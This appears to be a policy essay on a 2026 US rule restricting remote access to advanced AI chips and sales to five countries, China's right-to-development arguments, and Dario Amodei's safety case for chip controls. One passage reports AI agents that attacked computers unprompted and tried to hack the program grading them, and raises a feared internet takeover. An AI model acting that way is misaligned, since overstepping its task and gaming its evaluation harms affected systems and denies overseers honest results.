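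In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 24, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Guo did not mention a right to development when he criticised Taiwan's curbs on chip exports to South Africa. He accused Taiwan of destabilising supply chains and of "weaponizing chips" against the one-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. He added that mainland China had sold South Africa three times as many chips as Taiwan had in 2024, and that the curbs would "not substantively affect" South African industry. This would have made it hard for him to argue that they threatened the country's development.

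## The November 2026 US rule on remote access and five more countries

Fourteen months after Taiwan's threat to South Africa, the United States restricted chip exports to five more countries, four of them developing. Chinese officials again responded without mentioning a right to development. BIS announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so BIS can enforce it before considering public comments.

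BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any overseas data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

### Renting chips across a border

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could lawfully rent them abroad. BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An engineer in Beijing could use a processor in Malaysia, and no licence was needed because the processor stayed in Malaysia.

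Under the new BIS rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule does not simply declare that renting is an export, but it still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer, its owner or operator has to apply for a licence, even if someone else imported them.

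The rule covers companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of them, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule either, because BIS has set no minimum share of American content for this control, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. China's suspended rare-earth rule, by contrast, had a threshold of 0.1 per cent.

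### The threshold in chips

BIS counts computing power as significant when its combined processing score exceeds 12 million. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

Under this part of the rule, a Malaysian data centre could rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, but not 1,000. By CSIS's figures for the old country caps, about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 200 of its newer GB300s would reach the same score.

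That is a small amount for a large AI company. With cooling and servers, 758 H100s need about one megawatt, while ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. At 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed, they would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is too slow for training a leading model. But their memory could hold 21 copies of Kimi K3, the large open model that Moonshot released in July, so a smaller Chinese company could still run or adapt a good model abroad.

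A company might try to stay under the threshold by dividing its work among several data centres. BIS therefore adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster advise operators to check whether their sites count as linked, and suggest that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

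BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online, saying that they "do not pose the same national security threat". ByteDance could presumably go on using rented chips to select TikTok videos, but it would need a licence to train a large language model on the same chips. The exemption shows that BIS thinks data centre operators can tell at least some harmless uses from others. A critic could ask why BIS did not also exempt a Chinese hospital's diagnostic software. US officials might answer that recommender systems are a well-understood product, whereas a company could claim a medical purpose and train something else.

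The threshold also leaves the poorest countries on the embargo list some remote access to chips. A university in Kinshasa still cannot easily import an H100, but this rule would not stop it from renting a few dozen in Nairobi. Renting is roughly what Guterres recommended for the poorest countries.

Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide these applications case by case. It will accept public comments until 19 January. Operators may also have to worry about earlier deals that gave Chinese companies remote access, since Morrison Foerster say that BIS made "contestable" claims about the legal status of those deals. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have reason to object.

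### The five countries

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the licence requirement applies whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. A Malaysian bank that wanted advanced chips for its own use would need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), attributes the requirement to an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that chips sent there may end up with someone who is not allowed to buy them. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

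BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The new rule has no country caps, and it is easier to defend as a judgement of risk because BIS selected five countries instead of giving 150 the same allowance. But it is stricter for small buyers in those five. A university in Kuala Lumpur could have placed small orders without a licence under the Diffusion Rule, and would now appear to need one even for a single chip.

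The exclusion for American companies gives the five governments a more serious reason to complain. If a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter only has to report the shipment. Microsoft could fill a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian company next door would have to apply for one and wait. A Japanese or British company would also need a licence, although the Diffusion Rule had favoured allied countries.

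The exclusion is practical because American companies are subject to American courts, which makes it easier for BIS to investigate and punish them. But it also gives them an advantage over local competitors abroad. Malaysia could host plenty of computing power, with little of it owned by Malaysians. In 2025 the BRICS leaders, including those of Brazil and Indonesia, asked for "technological autonomy," which this arrangement makes harder to achieve.

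The rule could also affect local chip designers. When a factory such as TSMC makes an advanced logic chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, BIS presumes the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres unless the factory can show otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to show this for designers in countries to which AI chip exports need a licence. The five countries appear to be among them, so a start-up in Brazil might find it harder to have its own processor made.

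In May 2025, China's commerce ministry complained that the United States was taking away other countries' right to develop advanced chips. That complaint fits this part of the November rule better than it fit the guidance on Huawei, though it is still exaggerated.

### The official reasons and "super intelligence"

The announcement uses "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote, a presidential order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced one term with the other. The "SI chips" in the rule are the same processors that BIS used to call AI chips. The new term does not mean that BIS had adopted the concerns of AI safety researchers, who use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person.

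The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gave much the same reasons as before. It said that rented chips could be used to train and run models that help a hostile state to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. It did not list human rights abuses, which it had cited in 2022. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to treat remote access consistently with existing controls on shipments.

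That is a reasonable argument for the first part of the rule. If the United States has good grounds for keeping 10,000 H100s out of Shanghai, it has nearly the same grounds for stopping a Shanghai company from using 10,000 in Malaysia, because the company gets the same model either way. A rented chip is somewhat less dangerous, because the owner can switch it off and the Chinese army cannot carry it away, but neither safeguard helps once a model has been trained and copied. The argument does less to justify requiring a license for chips sold to a Malaysian bank with no Chinese customers. BIS has to justify that requirement by the risk of smuggling.

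In the press release, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president on security, had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This may complicate any complaint the five governments make about licences. They would normally take it to BIS, which issues the licences but apparently did not design this policy.

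BIS also warned other governments that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and might restrict imports from them, require new chip licences or downgrade their status in the export control system. It could also blacklist the people and companies involved. Under import restrictions, a country could lose American sales of goods unrelated to chips, such as furniture or palm oil, because its officials had not policed data centres strictly enough.

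China could use this threat to support a claim of economic coercion under Article 14 of the draft covenant, because the United States is telling other governments to help enforce its rule or face specified penalties. China would still have to show that the pressure breaks international law, and the covenant is not in force. But Malaysia or Brazil would have a better case under the article than China has had.

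### China's replies of 17 November

Guo Jiakun, who had accused the United States in January 2025 of denying developing countries a right to progress, responded for the foreign ministry the next day. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026), he called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". He said it overstretched national security, interfered in trade between China and other countries, disrupted supply chains and harmed "the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies".

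He did not refer to developing countries or to anyone's right to development. He mentioned development only when objecting to the suppression of "the development of China's high-tech industries", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, carried the same words in Chinese, so translation does not explain the omission.

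The commerce ministry took the same approach. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a spokesperson threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests". The ministry meant the interests of the Chinese state, although "development interests" sounds like the right to development. The spokesperson mentioned companies in other countries only as trading partners of Chinese ones.

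The contrast with January 2025 is striking because the facts now better supported the broader argument. In January 2025 Guo spoke of "developing countries, including China", although the caps would have let most of them buy plenty of chips. In November 2026 the United States named four developing countries, made local companies there apply for licences that American ones did not need, and threatened trade penalties. The journalist who asked Guo about the rule listed all five countries in the question.

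The simplest explanation is that Chinese companies had the most to lose, because the rule closed their main legal route to the best chips, while it added a licence requirement for Malaysian or Brazilian companies. A spokesperson defending Chinese companies' rental contracts might also have hesitated to present them as a matter of Malaysian development, particularly when the United States was alleging that chips were leaking to China. At the same briefing, a journalist asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States was investigating for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Yicai reported that Guo said he had already answered and that China's position on American chips was consistent.

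### The meeting in Shenzhen

China was also about to host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include the United States, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, in Shenzhen. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States were due to meet there on 19 November. Both Chinese ministries complained that the rule went against what Beijing and Washington had agreed, and the commerce ministry asked for a return to consultation. If China wanted to settle the matter with President Trump in person, it had reason to keep the dispute between the two governments.

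On 18 November, Xi told business leaders in Shenzhen that governments should remove barriers to trade and investment, cooperate more on AI and keep supply chains "stable and unimpeded". He also called for all economies to share in the benefits of development. He could have used the speech to object to the new chip rule on behalf of the region's developing countries, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary mentions neither the rule nor a right to development. The summary may be incomplete, though the ministry would have had little reason to omit a defence of its own argument.

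The leaders adopted a joint text, the Shenzhen Outlook, on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The Chinese Foreign Ministry lists eight main subjects in the text, including the digital economy, emerging technologies and capacity-building, but not export controls. The omission is unsurprising, since American officials also had to accept the text.

Chinese leaders had several other opportunities that month. On 4 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Thai counterpart chaired a meeting of the countries along the Mekong river, and Wang invited more of them to join WAICO, China's new AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang visited Thailand from 13 to 15 November and then attended a summit with South-East Asian leaders in Manila, where, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, China hoped to deepen cooperation on AI. The summit ended on the day BIS announced its rule. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang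 went to Singapore on 22 November for talks on joint projects, including an industrial park in Suzhou. China was courting most of the affected countries by offering cooperation, but it did not publicly ask them to join a protest against Washington.

Chinese officials had not given up the broader argument. Guo made it again on 4 December, but he was welcoming a UN resolution, which other governments can support without giving up much, rather than replying to a rule that affected some of them directly.

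### How the five governments reacted

Malaysia's government told the country's data centres to comply. It also asked Washington for the names of the companies importing the chips, and singled out investors from outside the United States, who do not benefit from the American exclusion.

After BIS accused Malaysia of being a likely route for diverted chips, Malaysia asked for the names of the importers, which it could use to check the charge and, if it was true, to act on it. In asking, Malaysia treated diversion as a real problem that the two governments could solve together. A government that believed no one may restrict its access to technology could have rejected the accusation as irrelevant. The request also puts some pressure on Washington, because the case for listing Malaysia becomes weaker if American officials cannot name the importers.

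Malaysia had an obvious interest in this approach. On CSIS's figures, ByteDance would have rented about 18 per cent of the country's data-centre capacity by 2027, so Malaysia would lose a lot of business if BIS refused the licences. But American companies can keep importing chips for most other purposes, and a quarrel with Washington could put their investments at risk too. If ByteDance left, Malaysia would mainly lose rent, tax and jobs. These matter for development, but they are different from Malaysians' ability to build and use AI, and the departure of Chinese tenants might even free some capacity for local users.

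The point about non-American investors is closer to China's argument. A government that wants to decide who may build on its territory is defending something like the power over development policy that Article 8 of the draft covenant would protect. But that power belongs to Malaysia, and it covers Japanese and European investors as well as Chinese ones. Malaysia could win better treatment for all these investors without accepting that the United States has a duty to sell chips to China.

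Singapore's government defended the country's reputation as a trusted hub, which is consistent with its support for export controls at the UN in 2021. Singapore depends largely on trade passing through it, so other governments' confidence in its controls matters more to it than any one shipment. The Megaspeed investigation made that confidence harder to keep. Arguing that export controls violate a right to development would have been the wrong defence, because it might have suggested that Singapore did not intend to enforce them.

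It is less clear how Indonesia, Brazil and Thailand took the rule. Indonesia and Brazil would be the better test of China's influence, since both are founding members of WAICO and had endorsed a BRICS statement that linked AI with the right to development. Both also have large data-centre plans. They can raise the matter at WAICO, but it does not provide chips to replace Nvidia's, and neither Chinese ministry offered any on 17 November. Brazil's position is especially awkward because it was already discussing cloud computing and semiconductors with China. It could use those talks to bargain for easier American licences, but the talks could also make American officials more suspicious.

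Thailand was less committed to China's AI diplomacy. Its prime minister had gone to the Shanghai conference in July mainly to ask for help against online fraud, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Mekong meeting in November grouped AI with cross-border crime, trade and disaster warning. For a government with these priorities, a dispute about chip licences would be one issue among many in its long relationships with China and the United States.

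Malaysia and Singapore, at least, responded as suppliers of data-centre space that wanted to keep their chips and their reputations. Each wanted something practical that Washington could grant, such as quick licences, fair treatment of investors or removal from the list. Declaring that the rule violated their right to development would not have won them any of these soon, and it would have aligned them with China, the country to which BIS suspected them of leaking chips.

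Their restraint is weak evidence that they think the rule is fair. BIS had threatened trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, so even a government that fully agreed with China's argument would have had good reason to keep quiet and tell its data centres to comply.

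## Whether the argument answers the safety case for chip controls

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In an essay of 12 September 2026, two months before BIS restricted remote access to AI chips, he urged the United States to keep China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also wanted it to act against smugglers and against the remote use of data centres outside China, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

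BIS gave military reasons for its rule, but Amodei was mostly worried that developers would lose control of their own AI systems, and he wanted the industry to slow down so that they could prevent this. He is probably the best-known advocate of the safety case for chip controls. According to this case, slowing rivals' access to compute lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. To answer him, Chinese officials would have to show either that the controls do not lower this risk or that developing countries should not bear the burden of lowering it.

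### What the extra time is for

The safety case starts from the importance of chips. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told the US Senate that access to chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap in AI. In May 2026, Anthropic called compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models", the most advanced models at any given time.

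Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that a shortage of chips in China would slow authoritarian governments for a few years and give democracies "a buffer that they can 'spend' on building powerful AI more carefully". He did not expect the buffer to last longer, because China would learn to make its own chips.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "an extra year or two" of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He had seen little point in a pause when critics of AI called for one in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, and researchers could not learn much from them. By September 2026 he had changed his mind. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computers without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading their work.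 He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises Amodei as saying that companies in democracies can slow down by no more than the length of their lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. If the lead is 18 months and they spend 12 on safety research, they have six left. Tang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, report that Anthropic had claimed in May that tighter chip controls and other measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Amodei wants about that much time for safety research, so using all of it would leave little or no lead.

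Amodei has two reasons for keeping China behind. He expects Chinese developers to take risks with AI that American ones are trying to avoid, and he fears that even if they succeed in controlling it, their government could use it to dominate democracies and repress its own people. If a Chinese laboratory proved it was careful, that would remove the worry about carelessness but make the worry about power worse, because its AI would work as the government intended. Only the worry about carelessness is a reason to buy time for research. The worry about power is closer to the military reasons BIS has given since 2022.

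The weakest part of the safety case is the assumption that American companies will use their lead to work on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, Amodei said that concern about racing and support for export controls "aren't really opposed". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, he listed the controls among measures that keep options open but "are not enough". Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company, which is a real step, but it released two new frontier models on 9 June, five days after calling for a coordinated slowdown.

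The US government has shown less interest in using the lead to slow down. The day after Amodei's September essay, President Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In January his administration had moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Amodei called the decision "crazy" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). If companies use their lead to go faster, the controls harm other countries without making anyone safer.

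A long American lead could also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites FP Analytics, which warned in a 2025 report that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but doubts that Amodei's adversarial framing will lead to good outcomes.

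### Replies from Beijing

China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay within two days. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry had accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly" a few days earlier. But the commerce ministry was responding to a different complaint, that Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from American models.

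Other official statements don't address the safety case either. In June, Mao Ning said that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). When Washington blacklisted more Chinese companies in September 2025, MOFCOM repeated its usual accusation of "overstretching the concept of national security". No Chinese official appears to have said publicly whether denying China compute would give safety researchers useful time.

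Chinese officials may not want to dignify the safety case with a reply, but they have accepted some of its premises. Xi warned in July 2026 about losing control of AI, and in October MOFCOM gave human control as one reason for its own draft export limits. These statements make it hard for them to argue that withholding technology never makes anyone safer.

Chinese state media have mostly attacked Amodei's motives. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the Global Times described his plan as a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb Chinese AI. An expert quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called such rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". Some American critics also suspect his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out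 that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. This commercial interest is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic check the safety case, but it doesn't make the case wrong.

Chinese scholars have engaged with it more seriously. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai examine Anthropic's June proposal that leading laboratories slow down together. The slowdown would give research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) time to catch up. They doubt that anyone could verify a pause, because companies can train models secretly in private data centres. They add that the technology would change several times while governments negotiated, and that no agreement could cover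 thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers.

These are good objections to an agreed pause, but weaker objections to chip controls. If inspectors cannot tell whether a Chinese laboratory has stopped training, American officials have more reason to limit its chips, which are easier to count. The point about small developers does more to weaken the case for controls, but it also weakens China's complaint. If people can build advanced AI without large stocks of hardware, withholding hardware neither delays them much nor deprives other countries of much.

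Yao and another colleague, Guo Borui, raised a better objection in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They noted that Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, and argued that a policy aimed at long-term human safety would ban them everywhere. One can make a similar objection to chip controls. If their purpose is to prevent accidents, access should depend on how carefully a laboratory works, wherever it is. Amodei can answer that he would not trust China's government even with safe AI, but that argument does not rely on the need for research time.

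Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, mainly worries that a few companies might keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with feeble versions. He wrote on his personal blog in September that developers should therefore supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. He also admitted that he kept working on technology he expected to end his own career, because other companies would build it anyway. Irene Zhang translates both passages in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu's admission suggests that Amodei is right about the pressure to race, and that four years of chip controls have not relieved it in China.

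### The argument from development to chips

Chinese officials have not set out the steps from the right to development to a complaint about chips either. An argument put together from their statements would go like this:

1. Every people has a right to take part in development and share in its benefits.
2. AI is becoming necessary for development.
3. A country needs advanced compute to use and build AI.
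4. US controls keep advanced compute from developing countries.
5. The American reasons for the controls do not justify this loss.

Most governments accept the right to development, though the 1986 Declaration that sets it out is not legally binding. A right to take part in development does not entitle a country to any particular machine, so the argument depends on its other claims.

It is too early to call AI necessary for development everywhere. A country without reliable electricity has more urgent needs, and many governments could improve health or schooling a great deal with older technology. But people who make the safety case are badly placed to press this objection. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that annual economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent may be possible. If a country began growing at 10 per cent two years later than it could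 have, its income would afterwards be lower by

1 − 1/1.10² ≈ 17 per cent

than without the delay, for as long as growth continued at that rate. If Amodei is wrong and AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, the controls cost developing countries less, but a catastrophe is also less likely. A supporter of the controls should therefore not assume very powerful AI when estimating the danger and ordinary AI when estimating the loss.

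A country could get much of this benefit by renting finished models from American companies, as long as the models remain available. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and they did not return until 1 July. A hospital in Jakarta that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it through no fault of its own. A country therefore has reason to want some chips of its own, on which it can run models that nobody can withdraw.

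### How much compute a country needs

Chinese officials usually speak of developing and using AI together, but the two need very different amounts of compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. Suppose a university in Indonesia wants to adapt a free model with 70 billion parameters to the country's languages, using 100 billion tokens of local text. It would need about

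6 × 70 billion × 100 billion = 4.2 × 10²² operations.

A hundred H100s, running at 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed, would finish in about six days. The same chips would take 40 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that both BIS and MOFCOM have used to identify very advanced models. The leading models of late 2026 probably took more operations than that.

The costs below use the price of about $25,000 per H100 implied by CSIS's estimate. The power figures include cooling and servers.

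| Task | H100s | Cost of chips | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading one copy of Kimi K3 | 35 | $0.9 million | 49 kilowatts | As long as needed |
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model | 100 | $2.5 million | 140 kilowatts | 6 days |
| Training with 10²⁶ operations | 14,600 | $365 million | 20 megawatts | 100 days |

A middle-income country could afford the first two projects without much difficulty, and they cover much of what its hospitals, schools and businesses might want from AI. Only the third could bring the country near the frontier, and that would also take skilled researchers and good training data.

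The safety case is mainly about the third. Amodei sees some danger in large data centres that only run models, because an undemocratic government could seize one and use its AI. But he considers this a lesser risk than China's ability to develop frontier AI, and adds that such data centres "don't pose much risk unless they are very large". So by his account, the safety case gives little reason to worry about a university with a hundred chips.

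### Where the compute is

Ownership of AI compute is extremely uneven, and so is its location. By SemiAnalysis's estimate of early 2025, the United States and the 18 allies exempt under the Diffusion Rule had more than 75 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. These countries have about one billion people, and the rest of the world has about 7.2 billion. Per person, the favoured countries had at least

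(75 ÷ 1) ÷ (25 ÷ 7.2) ≈ 22 times

as much capacity as everyone else. China held part of the remaining quarter, so the gap between the favoured countries and most developing ones was wider still. Bauschard notes that available estimates give the United States more than ten times as many data centres as China, though definitions vary and a count of buildings says little about the chips inside them.

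American controls cannot have caused most of this gap. When SemiAnalysis made its estimate, buyers in India, Brazil, Indonesia and most of Africa could still import as many Nvidia chips as they could pay for. Companies had built elsewhere because they found customers, money, engineers and reliable electricity there. The controls explain much more in China's case, since its companies had the money and skills to buy far more chips than Washington allowed.

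How much the controls hold back a university depends on its country. A university in Nairobi does not need a US licence to buy a hundred H100s. Its obstacles are the $2.5 million price and power cuts, and ending the controls would not remove either. A university in Kinshasa has the same problems and also needs a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. A well-funded university in Indonesia could probably pay for the chips and find 140 kilowatts of power, so the need for a US licence may be what delays its project.

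US controls therefore keep compute from some developing countries, but not from many others. Chinese officials overstate the effect when they speak for the Global South as a whole. But controls can preserve a gap they did not create, and this matters most to governments that have solved their other problems and are ready to buy chips.

### Who sets the limit

A defender of the controls can accept all of this and reply that a right to development has never included a right to train frontier models. That reply is persuasive, within limits, because a people can become healthier, richer and better educated without owning one of the world's most powerful AI systems, just as it can have electricity without enriching uranium.

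But the United States has not set the limit at frontier training. Since November 2026 an Indonesian company has apparently needed a licence for a single advanced chip, and the point about frontier models does not justify that rule. The United States has also changed its rules repeatedly on its own since 2022. In 2026 it eased its restrictions on sales to China, then tightened the rules for five other countries. A government planning a data centre could not have predicted these changes or appealed against them to anyone outside Washington.

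Defenders of the safety case have a good reply to the complaint about development, which is that people in poor countries would also suffer in an AI catastrophe. They might suffer more than Americans, because their hospitals and computer networks have fewer reserves. A government that defeated an effective safety measure in the name of its people's development would be protecting one of their interests by sacrificing a larger one.

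That is a reason for poor countries to want safety measures, but it does not mean that Washington alone should choose them. An Indonesian official could agree with Amodei about the danger and still ask why Indonesia should have to give up chips first. The incident that alarmed Amodei involved an American company's agents. American laboratories are closest to building the systems he fears, so the most direct way to gain time would be for them to slow down. Amodei does ask them to, but only as far as their lead allows, and he wants to keep others behind so that the lead is long enough.

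Karpf asks whether the AI industry should police itself. Countries that share the danger but have no vote in American elections have even more reason to ask who decides. At a minimum, Washington could publish its evidence about a country before listing it, let the country respond, and explain what would get it removed from the list.

China is not well placed to make this complaint on its own behalf. It is the strongest AI power after the United States, has its own chips and models, and is the country to which the safety case applies most directly. Four years ago, when China was the main country affected, a critic could have dismissed the whole argument on that ground. The United States has since extended the controls to other countries, so a critic now has to answer Indonesia's or Brazil's claims separately. Those claims are stronger than China's, but they do not strengthen China's own case.

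### A proportionality test for Indonesia

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to judge limits on rights. They ask whether a measure serves its aim, whether a milder one would serve it as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. BIS did not say that it listed Indonesia to gain time for safety research. Whether that aim would justify the licence requirement depends on the size of the order.

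The university's hundred H100s have a combined processing score of 1.58 million, about the same as 127 of Huawei's 910C chips. CSIS expected China to have made 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025. If those were all 910Cs and someone smuggled all hundred H100s to China, as BIS fears, the H100s would add less than one part in 14,000 to the Ascend chips' combined score. Refusing this one order would not noticeably slow Chinese AI.

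Buyers posing as universities could combine many orders of a hundred chips. If 146 of them each placed one such order and sent the chips to one site in China, a developer there could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. So the licence requirement serves the safety aim to the extent that BIS can use it to detect false buyers.

Milder measures could achieve most of this. BIS could ask the seller to report each small shipment and then check that the chips are still at the university. It already accepts reports in place of licences for American companies in Indonesia. It could also adopt the exemption for small orders that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed, and watch newly created buyers more closely. These measures would miss some smugglers, but so will licensing, because smugglers who make up a university can also lie on a licence application.

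The university loses little if BIS approves the order within a few weeks, but if the decision takes a year, researchers lose a year of work on local languages, while an American company in Jakarta can import the same chips without waiting. Small Indonesian buyers would face such delays for a very small gain in safety, so the requirement is hard to justify for them on safety grounds alone.

The test gives a different result for a company in Indonesia that plans to install 14,600 H100s and rent them to a Chinese AI developer. Those chips could train a very advanced model in a few months. Refusing the shipment would serve the aim directly, and a report afterwards would come too late if the developer had already copied the model. But BIS does not need to list Indonesia to prevent this, because the other half of the November rule requires a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that rents that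 much computing power to Chinese companies.

Refusing that licence would deprive Indonesia of rent, tax and jobs. In return, its people would share in whatever safety the world gained, which could be worth far more if Amodei is right about the danger. But they would benefit only if American developers used the time for research, which Indonesia has no way to enforce.

### Access in return for safeguards

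The United States could offer a country like Indonesia chips in return for inspections, on the model of the nuclear treaty. The agreement would be worth signing only if it specified which projects need inspection, how inspectors would check them, and what the seller owes a buyer that complies.

Oversight could start from the amounts of compute in the table. A university with a hundred chips could register them and accept an occasional visit. A data centre with more than about 758 H100s, BIS's threshold for significant computing power, could keep records of its large customers. One with around 14,600 or more could accept permanent inspectors, because it could train a very advanced model within months. Governments would have to lower these thresholds as chips and training methods improved, and would need to agree on how to do so.

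Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. They could check serial numbers in person, or have each chip respond to timed signals from computers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough response proves that the chip is nearby. These checks would reveal most smuggling but not what the chips were doing.

Inspectors could learn that by comparing a data centre's electricity use and records with what its customers said they were running. For the largest sites, they could adopt Amodei's proposal for American laboratories, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with the same kind of access as its employees. He took the idea partly from banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The Fudan scholars' doubts about secret training are serious here, but inspecting one Indonesian data centre is much easier than inspecting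 a whole country whose government wants to hide something.

Military sites would be harder to inspect. The Fudan scholars point out that eight American companies agreed in May 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, which foreign inspectors are unlikely to be allowed to examine. An agreement could start with civilian data centres, but buyers would notice that the United States was demanding inspections while exempting its own armed forces.

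As the seller, the United States would have to accept obligations too. It could promise to decide on applications by a fixed date, give reasons for refusals, and let someone other than the Commerce Department hear appeals. It would also have to promise not to cut off a buyer that followed the rules. After the events of June 2026, a sensible buyer would want that promise to cover finished models as well as chips.

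China is the hardest case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked in the ABC News report what such cooperation would look like to Beijing. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of trade restrictions to get both countries to slow down. The controls would then have a goal China could meet, but they would also be a clearer case of economic pressure.

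Giving China chips in return for inspections would shrink the American lead and the time Amodei hopes to gain from it. His fear of China's government would also remain, even if Chinese laboratories were careful. Without chips, though, China would have little reason to let inspectors in. Both governments would probably have to accept inspectors in their own leading laboratories before either could trust the other to slow down.

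Indonesia could negotiate inspections of its own data centres with the United States now, in return for easier access to chips, and it might agree to stop renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese developers. Chinese companies would lose as much as they do under the November rule. But Indonesia would have chosen the terms itself, so Chinese diplomats would find it much harder to say that Washington had taken away Indonesia's right to develop.
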